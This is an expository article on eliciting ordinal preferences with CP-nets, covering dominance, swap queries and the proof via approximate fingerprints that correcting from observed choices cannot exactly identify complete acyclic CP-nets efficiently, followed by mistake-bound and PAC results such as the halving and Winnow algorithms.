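# Learning a User's Ordinal Preferences by Asking Questions, and Why Observing Choices Is Not Enough

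## What a conditional preference network says and what a query asks

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants so that a program can choose or recommend for them. Recommender systems, product configurators and some medical decision aids depend on it. Much of the theory deals with ordinal preferences, which record that a person likes one option better than another but not by how much. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) gave the practical reason in *CP-nets*, a paper that first appeared in 2004. They argued that typical users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply detailed rankings or numerical utilities.

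The number of comparisons needed to rank a user's options grows very quickly with the number of features, or attributes, that describe them. An outcome is a complete option, with a value for every attribute, so n attributes with two possible values each give 2^n outcomes. Six attributes give 64 outcomes and twenty give just over a million. Any method of sorting 64 outcomes by asking about two at a time takes at least 296 questions in the worst case, and for twenty attributes the figure passes 19 million. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) point out in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that recommender systems may describe their products with thousands of attributes. Users won't rank outcomes one by one at that scale, so a program has to infer a relation over all the outcomes from a few answers, which it can do only if the preferences have some regularity to exploit.

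### Rows, parents and tables

The notation o ≻ o′ means that a person strictly prefers outcome o to outcome o′. No outcome is strictly preferred to itself, and if o ≻ o′ and o′ ≻ o″, then o ≻ o″. The relation is a complete ranking if it orders every pair of outcomes and a partial ranking if it leaves some pairs unordered. The outcomes in an unordered pair are incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference, in which a person considers two outcomes equally good. The standard model does not represent indifference.

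The model exploits a regularity that people use in ordinary speech. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that the round table would be better *ceteris paribus*, that is, if the two tables matched in everything else. He did not mean that any round table beats any square one, regardless of height, wood or price.

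Many such claims hold only under a condition. Let X be an attribute, let U be a set of other attributes, and let Y be whatever remains. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given U if, for every setting u of U, any values x₁ and x₂ of X, and any settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

x₁ u y₁ ≻ x₂ u y₁ exactly when x₁ u y₂ ≻ x₂ u y₂.

Once U is fixed, changing Y never changes which value of X the person prefers. The attributes in U are then the parents of X. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph with an arrow from each parent to each attribute that depends on it, plus a table for each attribute. The table has a row for each combination of parent values, giving the attribute's preferred value in that case.

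The saving comes from the number of comparisons each row settles. If X has k parents, one row of its table settles 2^(n−1−k) comparisons, one for each setting of the attributes other than X and its parents.

### The evening dress network

Koriche and Zanuttini adapt an example from Boutilier and colleagues. Susan works late at a robot factory and has to dress in a hurry for evening ceremonies. A domestic robot picks her outfit from whatever is clean. An outfit has six attributes: coat (trench or parka), hat (large or small), jacket (black or white), pants (black or white), shirt (red or white) and shoes (heels or flats). Susan's preferences involve only three of these attributes.

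| Attribute | Parents | Condition | Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | always | black to white |
| Pants | none | always | black to white |
| Shirt | jacket, pants | jacket black, pants black | red to white |
| Shirt | jacket, pants | jacket black, pants white | white to red |
| Shirt | jacket, pants | jacket white, pants black | white to red |
| Shirt | jacket, pants | jacket white, pants white | red to white |

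Susan prefers a black jacket and black pants, whatever else she wears. Her preferred shirt depends on both: she wants red when the jacket and pants match, to add some colour, and white when they differ, because red would be too much. The graph therefore has two arrows, from jacket to shirt and from pants to shirt. Koriche and Zanuttini define the size of a network as its number of rows plus its number of arrows (edges), which gives 6 + 2 = 8 here.

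This network is acyclic, because no attribute depends on itself through a chain of arrows. It is complete, because every table has a row for every combination of parent values. It is also 2-bounded, because no attribute has more than two parents (in a k-bounded network, none has more than k). It is not a tree, which is an acyclic network in which each attribute has at most one parent. Koriche and Zanuttini's other example is a tree. When Susan flies to a conference, her preferred departure time depends on the departure day, and her preferences over ticket class and stop-overs each depend on the departure time. That network is incomplete, because the stop-over table has only one of its two possible rows. Susan wants to fly direct at night but has no settled preference about stopping over on a day flight.

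The size of a network depends largely on k, the maximum number of parents an attribute can have. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculate the largest number of rows an acyclic k-bounded network can have. For n two-valued attributes, it is (n − k)·2^k + 2^k − 1. With twenty attributes and at most two parents each, the maximum is 75 rows for a relation over more than a million outcomes. With no bound on parents (k = n − 1), the maximum is 2^n − 1 rows, so the largest network is no more compact than a list of the outcomes.

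### Dominance and incomparable pairs

Each row compares outcomes that differ in one attribute, so comparing outcomes that differ in several requires chaining rows together. For example, in an outfit with a white jacket, black pants and a red shirt, the jacket and pants differ in color, so by the third shirt row, changing the shirt from red to white is an improvement. Changing the jacket from white to black is always an improvement. By transitivity, Susan prefers the resulting outfit of a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt to the original, although no row compares the two directly.

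An outcome o dominates another outcome o′ if a chain of single-attribute improvements leads from o′ to o. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, in an acyclic network, this happens exactly when o is above o′ in every complete ranking that respects all the rows. They also proved that an acyclic network always has at least one such ranking, though a network with cycles may have none.

The order of the steps can matter. Changing the jacket first in the example above would have made the outfit black, black and red. That is the best outfit, so no improving step leads from it to the white shirt.

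An outfit with a white jacket, black pants and a red shirt is incomparable to one with a black jacket, white pants and a white shirt. Any chain from the first to the second would have to turn black pants white, and no row makes that an improvement. A chain in the opposite direction would have to turn a black jacket white, and no row makes that an improvement either. Of the 28 pairs among the eight combinations of jacket, pants and shirt, the network orders 24 and leaves 4 unordered. Each of those 4 pairs compares a white jacket and black pants with a black jacket and white pants. When the coat, hat and shoes are included, the network orders only 192 of the 2,016 pairs of outfits, because it has no row that can change a coat.

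Incomparability here means that some complete rankings consistent with the rows place one outfit higher, and some place the other higher. Susan may well have a firm opinion about which garment should be the black one, but the network cannot record it, because ceteris paribus statements about jackets and about pants do not determine how to trade one against the other.

In other cases, the rows imply more than a person might expect. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable. Those three rows fix the whole ranking, which places fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one. Violating a parent's preference is always worse than violating one child's preference, but the rows may not determine whether it is worse than two or more violations lower in the network.

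Finding the best outcome is easy in an acyclic network. An algorithm visits the attributes from parents to children and gives each one its preferred value, given the values already chosen. This takes a number of steps proportional to n. The same procedure works when some values are fixed in advance. If only white pants are clean, the robot picks the black jacket and then the white shirt, because the jacket and pants differ in color.

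Testing whether one given outcome dominates another can be hard, because the search for a chain can run into dead ends, and an attribute may have to change and later change back so that another can improve. Even when the network is a single line of attributes, each the parent of the next, some pairs of outcomes need chains whose length grows with n². Boutilier and colleagues gave a quadratic-time algorithm for trees and showed that the problem stays manageable for polytrees (graphs with no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows) as long as the number of parents is bounded. The problem is NP-complete for networks that may have several routes between two attributes when one ignores direction, but never more than one along the arrows, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022), in *Complexity Results for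 Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, note that three parents per attribute are enough for this hardness. They also describe as open whether, in acyclic two-valued networks in general, a short chain exists whenever any chain does. For networks that may contain cycles, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that testing dominance is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe to be harder than NP-complete.

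### Why learners ask about swaps

A swap is a pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. In an acyclic network, a single row of that attribute's table determines which outcome the user prefers, and nothing else in the network can reverse it. For example, if two outfits have a black jacket, white pants and the same coat, hat and shoes, but one has a red shirt and the other a white shirt, the second row of the shirt table determines which outfit the user prefers.

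That needs an argument, because a chain of changes through other attributes might also connect the two outcomes. Koriche and Zanuttini rule this out. Suppose a chain leads from o′ to o, which differ only in attribute X. Any changes to attributes other than X and its ancestors in the graph can be discarded. If any ancestors change, at least one of them has parents that never change. The same row of that ancestor's table applies throughout, so once it improves, it can never return to its original value. But it must return, because o and o′ agree on it. Hence no ancestor changes, the chain consists of one change to X, and a row of X's table must directly permit that change.

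Two networks that agree on every swap also agree on every pair of outcomes, because every row is a statement about swaps and dominance comes from chaining rows together. Alanazi and colleagues add that two different networks always disagree on at least one swap, provided that neither contains dummy parents. A dummy parent is an attribute that has an arrow to another but never affects the preference. Making the hat a parent of the shirt, for example, would expand the shirt table from four rows to eight and list each preference twice, without changing what Susan prefers. Koriche and Zanuttini proved that every acyclic network has a single smallest form, which has no dummy parents, so it makes sense to speak of *the* network that a learner is trying to find.

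We can also identify the parents from the swaps. With a black jacket and black pants, Susan prefers the red shirt, but with the same jacket and white pants, she prefers the white shirt. Only the pants differ between the two questions, so the pants must be a parent of the shirt.

Another reason to favour swaps is that people may find them easier to judge. Alanazi and colleagues offer the intuition that a buyer may struggle to choose between two laptops that each have a feature the other lacks, but will find it easier if the laptops differ in only one respect. Koriche and Zanuttini cite Green and Srinivasan's observation that people compare options meaningfully when the options differ in very few attributes. Alanazi and colleagues acknowledge that results about swaps do not carry over to applications where the available comparisons are between arbitrary pairs, as they often will be.

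### Two kinds of query

The standard framework for learning by asking comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). A learner wants to identify an unknown set L* and knows only that it belongs to some family of candidates. In a membership query, the learner picks an element and asks whether L* contains it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a candidate set L. The reply is "yes" if L = L*; otherwise the learner receives a counterexample, an element in exactly one of the two sets. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, and a method succeeds only if it works for every possible one.

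Angluin's example is a ranking of poker hands. L* is the set of pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query asks whether one hand beats another, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and here the answer is no. An equivalence query proposes a rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The twos against the jacks would be a counterexample, since the twos would win under this rule. So would a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, since the queen-high hand wins but the rule does not count it as a win.

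For preferences, the elements are ordered pairs of outcomes, and L* contains the pairs (o, o′) for which the user prefers o to o′. In a membership query, the learner chooses a pair (o, o′) and asks whether the user prefers o to o′. A "no" may mean that the user prefers o′ or that the two outcomes are incomparable, and a learner that needs to know which must ask again with the pair reversed. For swaps in complete networks, a "no" means that the user prefers o′, because the user always prefers one of the two outcomes.

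In an equivalence query, the robot proposes an entire CP-net. Suppose its proposal has the right rows for jacket and pants but only one row for the shirt, which ranks red over white in all circumstances. One possible counterexample is a black jacket and white pants with a white shirt, paired with the same outfit with a red shirt. Susan prefers the white shirt there and the proposal does not include that preference, so the counterexample is positive. The reversed pair is a negative counterexample because the proposal ranks red above white and Susan does not. Koriche and Zanuttini observe that whenever a proposed network is wrong, at least one swap is a counterexample.

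Few people could look at a graph full of tables and confirm that it correctly describes their preferences. Angluin acknowledged that human experts have this difficulty, and Koriche and Zanuttini treat the equivalence query as a model of correction from observed choices.

### Exact identification and approximate learning

A learner achieves exact identification if it always stops and its final answer equals L*. For CP-nets, the final network must match the user's preferences on every pair of outcomes, including pairs that will never come up in practice.

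Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a weaker requirement. Angluin takes the criterion from Valiant, who introduced it in 1984. The learner receives examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution it does not know, each labeled by whether it belongs to L*. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with L* on the next random example. For any small ε and δ chosen beforehand, the learner must, with probability greater than 1 − δ, stop with a hypothesis whose error is below ε.

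The robot's error rate depends on how the examples are distributed. Suppose the examples are comparisons between shirts on actual evenings, and Susan wears white pants on one evening in a hundred. A robot that has both white-pants rows of the shirt table backwards will be wrong on about 1 per cent of the examples. It has learned well enough if ε is 5 per cent, but it fails the standard of exact identification and will hand Susan the wrong shirt when she wears white pants.

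Any method that identifies exactly with equivalence queries can be turned into a PAC method. In place of the i-th equivalence query, Angluin has the learner draw about (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) random labelled examples and check the current hypothesis against them. An example that contradicts the hypothesis serves as the counterexample, and the learner stops if there is none. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query takes 74 examples and the tenth takes 199.

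A PAC learner cannot always be converted efficiently into an exact learner that uses equivalence queries. Suppose the target is a single unknown string of n binary digits. A learner restricted to equivalence queries can only guess strings, and an adversary can return each wrong guess as its own counterexample, which eliminates only that string. The learner therefore needs 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. A PAC learner needs a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n, because a string that rarely appears among the examples contributes almost nothing to the error. Proving that exact identification is infeasible therefore does not prove that approximate learning is infeasible.

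### The missing graph

If the robot already knew the arrows in Susan's network, and knew that the network was complete, it could learn the rest with six membership queries, one for each table row. Koriche and Zanuttini, and also Alanazi and colleagues, stress that in practice the learner does not have the graph. It has to discover which attributes matter and what each one depends on, as well as fill in the tables.

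Even with a limit of two parents, the shirt could have any of 499,501 parent sets in a network of 1,000 attributes. The answers can also mislead. A robot that asks about shirts with a black jacket and black pants, and then with a white jacket and white pants, will hear "red" both times. It might conclude that the shirt depends on neither garment, when it depends on both. If two swaps differ in only one other attribute and get different answers, that attribute must be a parent. Matching answers don't rule it out, because a parent may make a difference under only one combination of the other parents' values, and questions asked under any other combination will miss it.

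## The proof that corrections from observed choices are not enough

A program can try to learn a user's preferences without asking questions by keeping a working CP-net, using it to predict the user's choices, and revising it whenever a choice contradicts the prediction. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries* (2009), Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no such program can guarantee to identify the user's preferences exactly after a polynomial number of corrections, if its working network has to stay compact and the corrections can be as unhelpful as possible. Their 2010 article gives the argument in full.

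### Watching as a series of equivalence queries

Koriche and Zanuttini describe two ways of carrying out an equivalence query without showing the user a network. In the offline version, the program searches recorded comparisons for one that its CP-net gets wrong. That comparison is the counterexample, and if there is none, the program stops. In the online version, the program watches the user, and a choice that contradicts the CP-net is the counterexample.

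Susan's robot learns online. Suppose it has learned only that she prefers a black jacket to a white one. One evening the white pants are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket and black pants. So far it has no row for shirts, and it chooses a white one. Susan is late and changes at most one item. She swaps the white shirt for the red one, and the robot adds a row that ranks red above white. Before the next ceremony only the white pants are clean. The robot lays out the red shirt, and Susan swaps it for the white one.

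The robot can now infer that Susan's choice of shirt depends on something that differed between the two evenings. If the coat, the hat and the shoes differed as well as the pants, it cannot work out from the two corrections which garment mattered. In Koriche and Zanuttini's story, the robot asks Susan two questions the next morning and finds that it was the pants. A robot that can only watch has to guess and wait for another correction.

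A correction can also involve several attributes at once. In the flight example, the robot lists the available flights in an order consistent with its network. When Susan books a flight other than the top one, the two flights form a counterexample. In one case, she passes over a night flight in economy class for a day flight in business class, so the pair differs in both departure time and ticket class.

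A method that needs at most a given number of equivalence queries makes at most that many mistakes when it learns by watching. To carry a negative result from equivalence queries over to watching, we need a setting in which the observed choices can be as unhelpful as the worst counterexamples. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies such a setting. The learner predicts a response, finds out whether it was correct and revises its hypothesis, while an adversary may select and order the examples. If the adversary always presents the choice that would have been the worst counterexample to the current network, learning by watching is no easier than learning with equivalence queries.

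An equivalence query gives the learner more information than real observation does, in two ways. It returns a counterexample whenever the network is wrong, whereas a user may go for years without facing a choice that exposes the error. It also labels every counterexample correctly, whereas a booking shows only that Susan took one flight and not another, which she might also do if the two were incomparable for her. In one respect, the model makes learning harder than it is in ordinary life, because an adversary picks the counterexamples, while nobody selects the choices Susan faces to keep her robot from learning.

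Researchers still use this reading. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to recommendation systems and language models. Developers deploy these systems, let them run while users flag bad responses, and then revise them.

### Approximate fingerprints

The method of proof comes from Angluin's *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990), which used it to show that equivalence queries alone cannot efficiently identify finite automata, context-free grammars or certain standard forms of logical formula. The method generalises the example of the unknown binary string, in which each counterexample eliminated only one candidate. Angluin saw that the adversary can let an answer eliminate more than one candidate, as long as every answer eliminates only a very small share of them.

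Let Γ be a set of candidates for the user's preference relation, and let N be the network that the learner proposes. A pair of outcomes (o, o′) is an α-fingerprint of Γ according to N if less than a fraction α of the candidates agree with N about whether the user prefers o to o′. An adversary who wants to reveal little replies that N is wrong and gives this pair as the counterexample. The learner can then rule out only the candidates that agreed with N on the pair, which make up less than a fraction α of Γ.

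Koriche and Zanuttini adapt Angluin's definition to CP-nets as follows. A class of preference relations has approximate fingerprints if, for every polynomial p(n), it contains a set Γ with two properties once n is large enough:

- Γ has at least two members.
- For every network in the class of size at most p(n), some pair of outcomes is a 1/p(n)-fingerprint of Γ.

Angluin proved that no class with this property has a polynomial-time learner that uses only equivalence queries. Suppose such a learner existed. It could ask only polynomially many queries and write only hypotheses of polynomial size. Choose a polynomial q that is at least twice its time limit, and take a set Γ in which every hypothesis the learner can write has a 1/q-fingerprint. Each answer removes less than 1/q of the candidates in Γ, and the learner has time for at most q/2 queries, so more than half of the candidates remain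 when its time runs out. Since Γ had at least two members, at least two remain. Whichever network the learner then names, a different candidate also fits every answer so far and could be the correct one.

The adversary in this proof does not need to start with a particular user, because every surviving candidate is consistent with all the answers. So for any given deterministic learner, there is a possible user with fixed preferences for whom every correction would have been true.

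The argument counts information and assumes nothing about computing speed, so a learner with unlimited computing power between queries would also fail, as Gavaldà (1994) points out in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*. The hardness of dominance testing, by contrast, rests on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Gavaldà also proved that approximate fingerprints are the only informational obstacle. Every class without them has a strategy that identifies its members with polynomially many equivalence queries, although finding the right queries may take a great deal of computation.

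### One attribute with ten hidden parents

Koriche and Zanuttini prove in their Theorem 1 that complete acyclic CP-nets have approximate fingerprints even if every counterexample is a swap, so the difficulty does not come from dominance testing.

As an example of the construction, suppose a machine has 1,024 optional extras, one of which is a control panel. A customer always prefers to have each of ten other extras. She prefers to have the panel if the machine has all ten, and to do without it otherwise. Her network records no preference about the remaining 1,013 extras. In general, with n attributes, there are log₂ n hidden parents, which is 10 when n is 1,024.

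The customer's network has one row for each of the ten extras, 1,024 rows for the panel and ten arrows, so its size is 1,044. Suppose the program is given all of this except which ten extras matter. There are then C(1023, 10), or about 3.3 × 10^23, candidate networks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose the program can propose any complete acyclic network of size at most n², which is 1,048,576. This limit is generous, since the right answer is about a thousand times smaller. The adversary has a reply for each of two cases.

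If the proposed network never ranks having the panel above not having it, the customer orders a machine with every extra, including the panel. The proposal is wrong about this choice, but the correction eliminates none of the candidates. They all predicted the choice, because a machine with every extra must include the right ten.

Otherwise, the proposed network has a row that favours the panel under some condition. Because the network is complete, each added parent doubles the number of rows in the panel's table. Twenty-one parents would need 2,097,152 rows, which is over the limit, so the condition can mention at most 20 extras. The adversary picks a machine that satisfies the condition and has exactly 20 extras besides the panel. The proposed network predicts that the customer will want the panel on this machine, but she declines it.

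The program learns from this only that the ten important extras are not all among those 20. It can cross off the C(20, 10) = 184,756 sets of ten that lie inside the 20. Dividing the number of candidates by 184,756 gives about 1.8 × 10^18 corrections before only one candidate is left. At one correction per second, that would take 57 billion years.

Even this count makes the program look better than it is. If the condition calls for fewer than ten extras, the customer can order a machine with only those extras and decline the panel. Every candidate predicts that choice. Koriche and Zanuttini add extras until the machine has 20 so that one calculation covers all conditions.

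The table shows what happens at n = 1,024 if the program may write larger networks.

| Largest network allowed | Most parents the panel can have | Most candidates one correction removes | Corrections needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² (about 10^6) | 20 | 184,756 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| n³ (about 10^9) | 30 | 30,045,015 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| n⁴ (about 10^12) | 40 | 847,660,528 | 3.9 × 10^14 |

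A program that could store a trillion table rows would still need hundreds of trillions of corrections.

For general n and a size limit of n^k, the panel can have at most k log n parents. The share of candidates that one correction removes is then

C(k log n, log n) / C(n − 1, log n) ≤ (k log n / (n − 1))^(log n).

This is below 1/n^k once (n − 1)/log n exceeds k·2^k, which happens for every k when n is large enough. The exponent log n grows with n, so the number of corrections eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. With a size limit of n², the number of corrections required is 1.8 × 10^18 at n = 1,024, which is close to n^6. At n = 1,048,576 it is about 8 × 10^90, while n^6 is 1.3 × 10^36.

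The construction needs a number of parents that grows with n. If the panel depended on just two extras, there would be C(1023, 2) = 522,753 candidates, and a program could propose them one after another within n² queries. The proof also uses completeness to limit the length of a condition, because an incomplete table could include a row with a long condition without including all the other rows. Koriche and Zanuttini state in their abstract that acyclic CP-nets are not learnable with equivalence queries alone, but the corollary they draw from Theorem 1 is about complete ones, and Alanazi and colleagues restate it in that narrower form.

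A program that can ask questions could easily discover the customer's preference. It could take a machine with every extra, leave out one, and ask whether she still wants the panel. If she says no, the missing extra is one of the ten. A program that only watches cannot arrange this comparison, and the adversary never presents it.

### Chains in an unknown order

The problem remains even in trees, where no attribute has more than one parent and so there are no large sets of parents to hide. Koriche and Zanuttini's Theorem 3 shows that trees also have approximate fingerprints, though here the two outcomes in a counterexample may differ in any number of attributes.

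The candidates are chains. A customer wants a first extra whatever else she has, a second once she has the first, a third once she has the second, and so on through all n extras. Without the preceding extra she has no settled preference about the next one, so the tables are incomplete. The program is given the form of her preferences but not the order of the extras, which leaves n! candidates.

Improvements can add extras but never remove them, and an extra can be added only after the one before it in the customer's order. Starting from the bare machine, which has no extras, she can therefore reach only one machine with exactly n/2 extras, the one with the first n/2 in her order. That machine is better than the bare machine, and every other machine with n/2 extras is incomparable to the bare machine.

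The adversary again has two replies, whatever the program proposes (n is even, for simplicity). Suppose that in the proposed network some machine with at least n/2 extras dominates the bare one. A chain of single changes then leads from no extras to at least n/2, and somewhere along it is a machine with exactly n/2. The network ranks that machine above the bare one as well. The adversary answers that the customer does not prefer it. The only candidates that this rules out are the orders that begin with exactly those n/2 extras. There are (n/2)! ways to arrange the first half and (n/2)! ways to arrange the second, so the share removed is

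(n/2)! × (n/2)! / n! = 1/C(n, n/2).

If no machine with n/2 or more extras dominates the bare machine in the proposed network, the adversary answers that the customer prefers the machine with every extra to the bare one. This preference holds for all the candidates, so the answer eliminates none of them.

For example, four extras A, B, C and D can be ordered in 24 ways. Suppose the program proposes the order A, B, C, D, and the adversary replies that the customer does not prefer a machine with only A and B to one with no extras. This removes the four orders in which A and B come first (ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC) and leaves 20. No reply of this kind removes more than four orders, so the program may need six corrections.

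With 20 extras, there are 20! candidates, about 2.4 × 10^18. One correction removes at most 10! × 10! of them, about 1.3 × 10^13, so the program may need C(20, 10) = 184,756 corrections to find a network with 20 rows and 19 arrows. With 40 extras it may need about 1.4 × 10^11 corrections, and with 100 extras about 10^29. Koriche and Zanuttini show that one correction removes at most a share (n + 1)/2^n of the candidates, which eventually falls below the reciprocal of every polynomial.

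The size limit that mattered for the control panel has no effect here. A tree has at most two rows and one arrow per attribute, so its size is at most 3n and every tree counts as compact. The argument relies only on the way dominance passes through one attribute at a time, not on the proposal being a tree, so a program that proposed larger CP-nets would receive the same unhelpful answers.

These corrections are so weak because the two outcomes can differ in many attributes. From a swap, the program can learn which attribute's table is wrong, but from a pair that differs in ten attributes, it learns only that some link in a long chain of improvements is missing. Theorem 3 does not cover trees when every counterexample is a swap.

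### What follows from the two theorems

No learner that uses only equivalence queries can be guaranteed to identify every complete acyclic CP-net exactly with polynomially many queries, if each hypothesis is a CP-net of polynomial size and the counterexamples may be the worst possible. The same is true of tree CP-nets if the counterexamples may be arbitrary pairs. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the number of attributes and the size of the user's own network.

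A learner could eventually identify the preferences in these proofs. There are finitely many CP-nets for any fixed number of attributes, so the learner could propose them in order of size and discard each one that a correction refutes until it reached the right one. The theorems concern how long learning can take for the hardest users, and neither implies that a network as small as Susan's would take long to learn.

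Both conditions in the statement are necessary. Braverman and colleagues trace the equivalence-query model's pessimistic results to the same two conditions, that the learner must propose hypotheses from the given class and that the environment may return the worst counterexample. Relaxing either one greatly changes the figures for the control panel. Angluin and Dohrn's *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (2017) gives a method for counterexamples drawn at random from a known distribution. On average, it needs no more queries than the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 78 for the 3.3 × 10^23 possible sets of extras. Littlestone's halving algorithm keeps the worst-case counterexamples but predicts by a majority vote of the surviving candidates, and this vote need not correspond to any compact CP-net. It also makes at most 78 mistakes.

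Littlestone's bound also limits Koriche and Zanuttini's further conclusion that no learner can predict a user's choices between swaps with only polynomially many mistakes. The conclusion holds for a program whose predictions come from a compact CP-net, as the robot's do, but not for every program that predicts choices. Angluin similarly cautioned in 1990 that the negative results from her method depend critically on the form in which the learner writes its hypotheses, and that they do not rule out efficient PAC learning or efficient prediction.

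## What observed choices can teach

The impossibility proof for complete networks relies on four assumptions: exact identification, worst-case corrections, compact CP-nets as hypotheses, and a number of parents that grows with n. Someone who has only a log of a user's choices can often drop at least one of these assumptions and then learn much more from the log.

### Predictions that do not come from a compact network

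A program that uses Littlestone's halving algorithm on the control panel makes at most 78 mistakes. The program starts with all 3.3 × 10^23 candidate networks and predicts by majority vote. When a prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the program discards them. After m mistakes, at most 1/2^m of the original candidates remain. The program never discards the customer's own network, so 2^m cannot exceed 3.3 × 10^23, and m is at most 78.

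This bound holds no matter how unhelpful the choices are. For the chains of 20 extras in an unknown order, the same argument limits the mistakes to log₂(20!), or 61. A program that had to propose a CP-net each time might need 184,756 corrections.

The impossibility proof does not apply to the majority vote, because no compact CP-net makes the same predictions. Before the customer has chosen anything, the majority predicts that she will want the panel only if the machine has at least 955 of the other 1,023 extras. Any one of those extras can change the result, so a CP-net that made the same predictions would need a panel table with 2^1,023 rows. The adversary's main reply in the proof, that the customer declines the panel on a machine with 20 extras, also matches the vote's prediction.

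A learner is proper if all its hypotheses have the same form as the target, and improper otherwise. The halving algorithm is improper, and it is impractical here because it has to keep track of so many candidates. But two fast improper methods also make few mistakes.

One program starts with a list of all 1,023 extras and predicts that the customer will want the panel only if the machine has everything on the list. When she takes the panel on a machine that lacks some listed extras, those extras cannot be among the ten, so the program removes them. It never removes any of the ten, so it makes at most 1,013 mistakes. The other program, Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, gives each extra a weight and predicts that the customer will decline the panel if the total weight of the missing extras is high enough. If she declines unexpectedly, it doubles the weights of the missing extras, and if she accepts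 unexpectedly, it sets them to zero.

| Method of prediction | Mistakes about the control panel in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Complete CP-net of size at most n² | at least 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Striking extras off a list | at most 1,013 |
| Winnow | at most 201 |
| Majority vote (halving) | at most 78 |

The list of extras is a short hypothesis, and it becomes enormous only when written out as a complete table. Koriche and Zanuttini discuss a notation that would make the list compact by merging rows with the same preference. However, they prove that learning possibly incomplete tables in that notation is at least as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "ands"), even with membership queries. In 2010 they described learning such formulas as a long-standing open problem.

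The halving argument also works for complete acyclic networks in general. To specify a network with v tables, e arrows and r rows, it is enough to name the v attributes, the two ends of each arrow and the preferred value in each row. That takes about r + (v + 2e) log₂ n binary digits, and a majority vote over all such networks makes at most that many mistakes. The customer's network has 11 tables, 10 arrows and 1,034 rows, so a program given only those three numbers, and not told that the panel is the attribute with parents, would make at most 1,344 mistakes.

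Koriche and Zanuttini base their conclusion about prediction mistakes on Littlestone's result that learning with few mistakes is essentially equivalent to learning from equivalence queries. Littlestone's proof uses the learner's current prediction rule, whatever its form, as the hypothesis in a query. Koriche and Zanuttini allow only CP-nets as hypotheses in their queries, so their conclusion does not extend to a learner that predicts by majority vote.

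A method that makes few mistakes can still take too long to run. The control panel is easy to predict because the customer wants it only when all ten extras are present. But a table with ten parents can follow any of 2^1,024 patterns, and for most of them a single choice does not rule out any particular extra. A majority vote over all the patterns and all the sets of ten would make at most 1,102 mistakes, but checking the sets one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about ten million years.

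A function that depends on only k of its n inputs is a k-junta. Trying every set of k inputs takes time of order n^k, which exceeds every polynomial when k is log₂ n. It has long been an open problem whether a polynomial-time method can learn juntas of that size, even from uniformly random examples. A fast program that learned to predict swaps for every complete acyclic CP-net would solve this problem, because a table with log₂ n parents has only n rows and so counts as compact.

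### How the number of parents changes the result

If no attribute has a parent, a program can identify the network exactly from observed choices, even with the worst counterexamples. In such a network, o dominates o′ only if the user prefers o's value on every attribute where the two differ. The program starts with no rows. Whenever it learns of a preference that its network lacks, it adds any missing rows for the attributes on which the two outcomes differ. It never adds a wrong row, and every correction adds at least one new row, so it finishes after at most n corrections.

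If each attribute has at most k parents and every counterexample is a swap, a program can keep a list of possible parent sets for each attribute. It rules out a set when two choices share the same values for those parents but show opposite preferences. To build an acyclic network from the remaining sets, it places the attributes one at a time and gives each one parents that it has already placed. Each counterexample either fills a row for one parent set or rules that set out.

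With 20 attributes and at most two parents each, every attribute has 191 possible parent sets. Each set can account for at most five corrections, four to fill its rows and one to rule it out. The program therefore needs at most 20 × 191 × 5 = 19,100 corrections when the user's network is complete. For any fixed k, this bound is polynomial in n, though k is in the exponent. A majority vote over the same networks makes at most 231 mistakes.

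When the number of parents has no limit, even the majority vote cannot do much better than learning every row separately. Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi (2016) count about 4.1 × 10^21 acyclic networks over six two-valued attributes in their tutorial *CP-nets*, so the vote makes at most 71 mistakes. But if each attribute depends on all the earlier ones, the tables have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 rows, and each row can go either way. An adversary can present one swap for each row and contradict every prediction, forcing any deterministic predictor to make 63 mistakes. The program therefore learns almost nothing about rows that are missing from a log of such a user's choices.

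### Random choices and an approximate goal

The control panel is easy for a PAC learner if, for example, each extra is present with probability one half, independently of the others. Only one machine in 1,024 then has all ten extras that matter to the customer. A program that always predicts she will decline the panel is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time, even though it has not identified any of the ten.

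A counting argument shows how many choices are enough. A network whose error exceeds ε fits m random choices with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are H possible networks, the chance that any of the bad ones fits is at most H(1 − ε)^m. This is below δ once m exceeds

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 20 attributes and at most two parents each, there are at most 191^20 × 16^20 complete networks. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,270 random choices between outcomes that differ in one attribute are enough, although there are more than a million outcomes. With 1,000 attributes, the number rises to about 318,000. Any complete acyclic network that fits all the choices and stays within the parent limit will then, with probability at least 95%, wrongly predict at most 5% of new choices drawn the same way.

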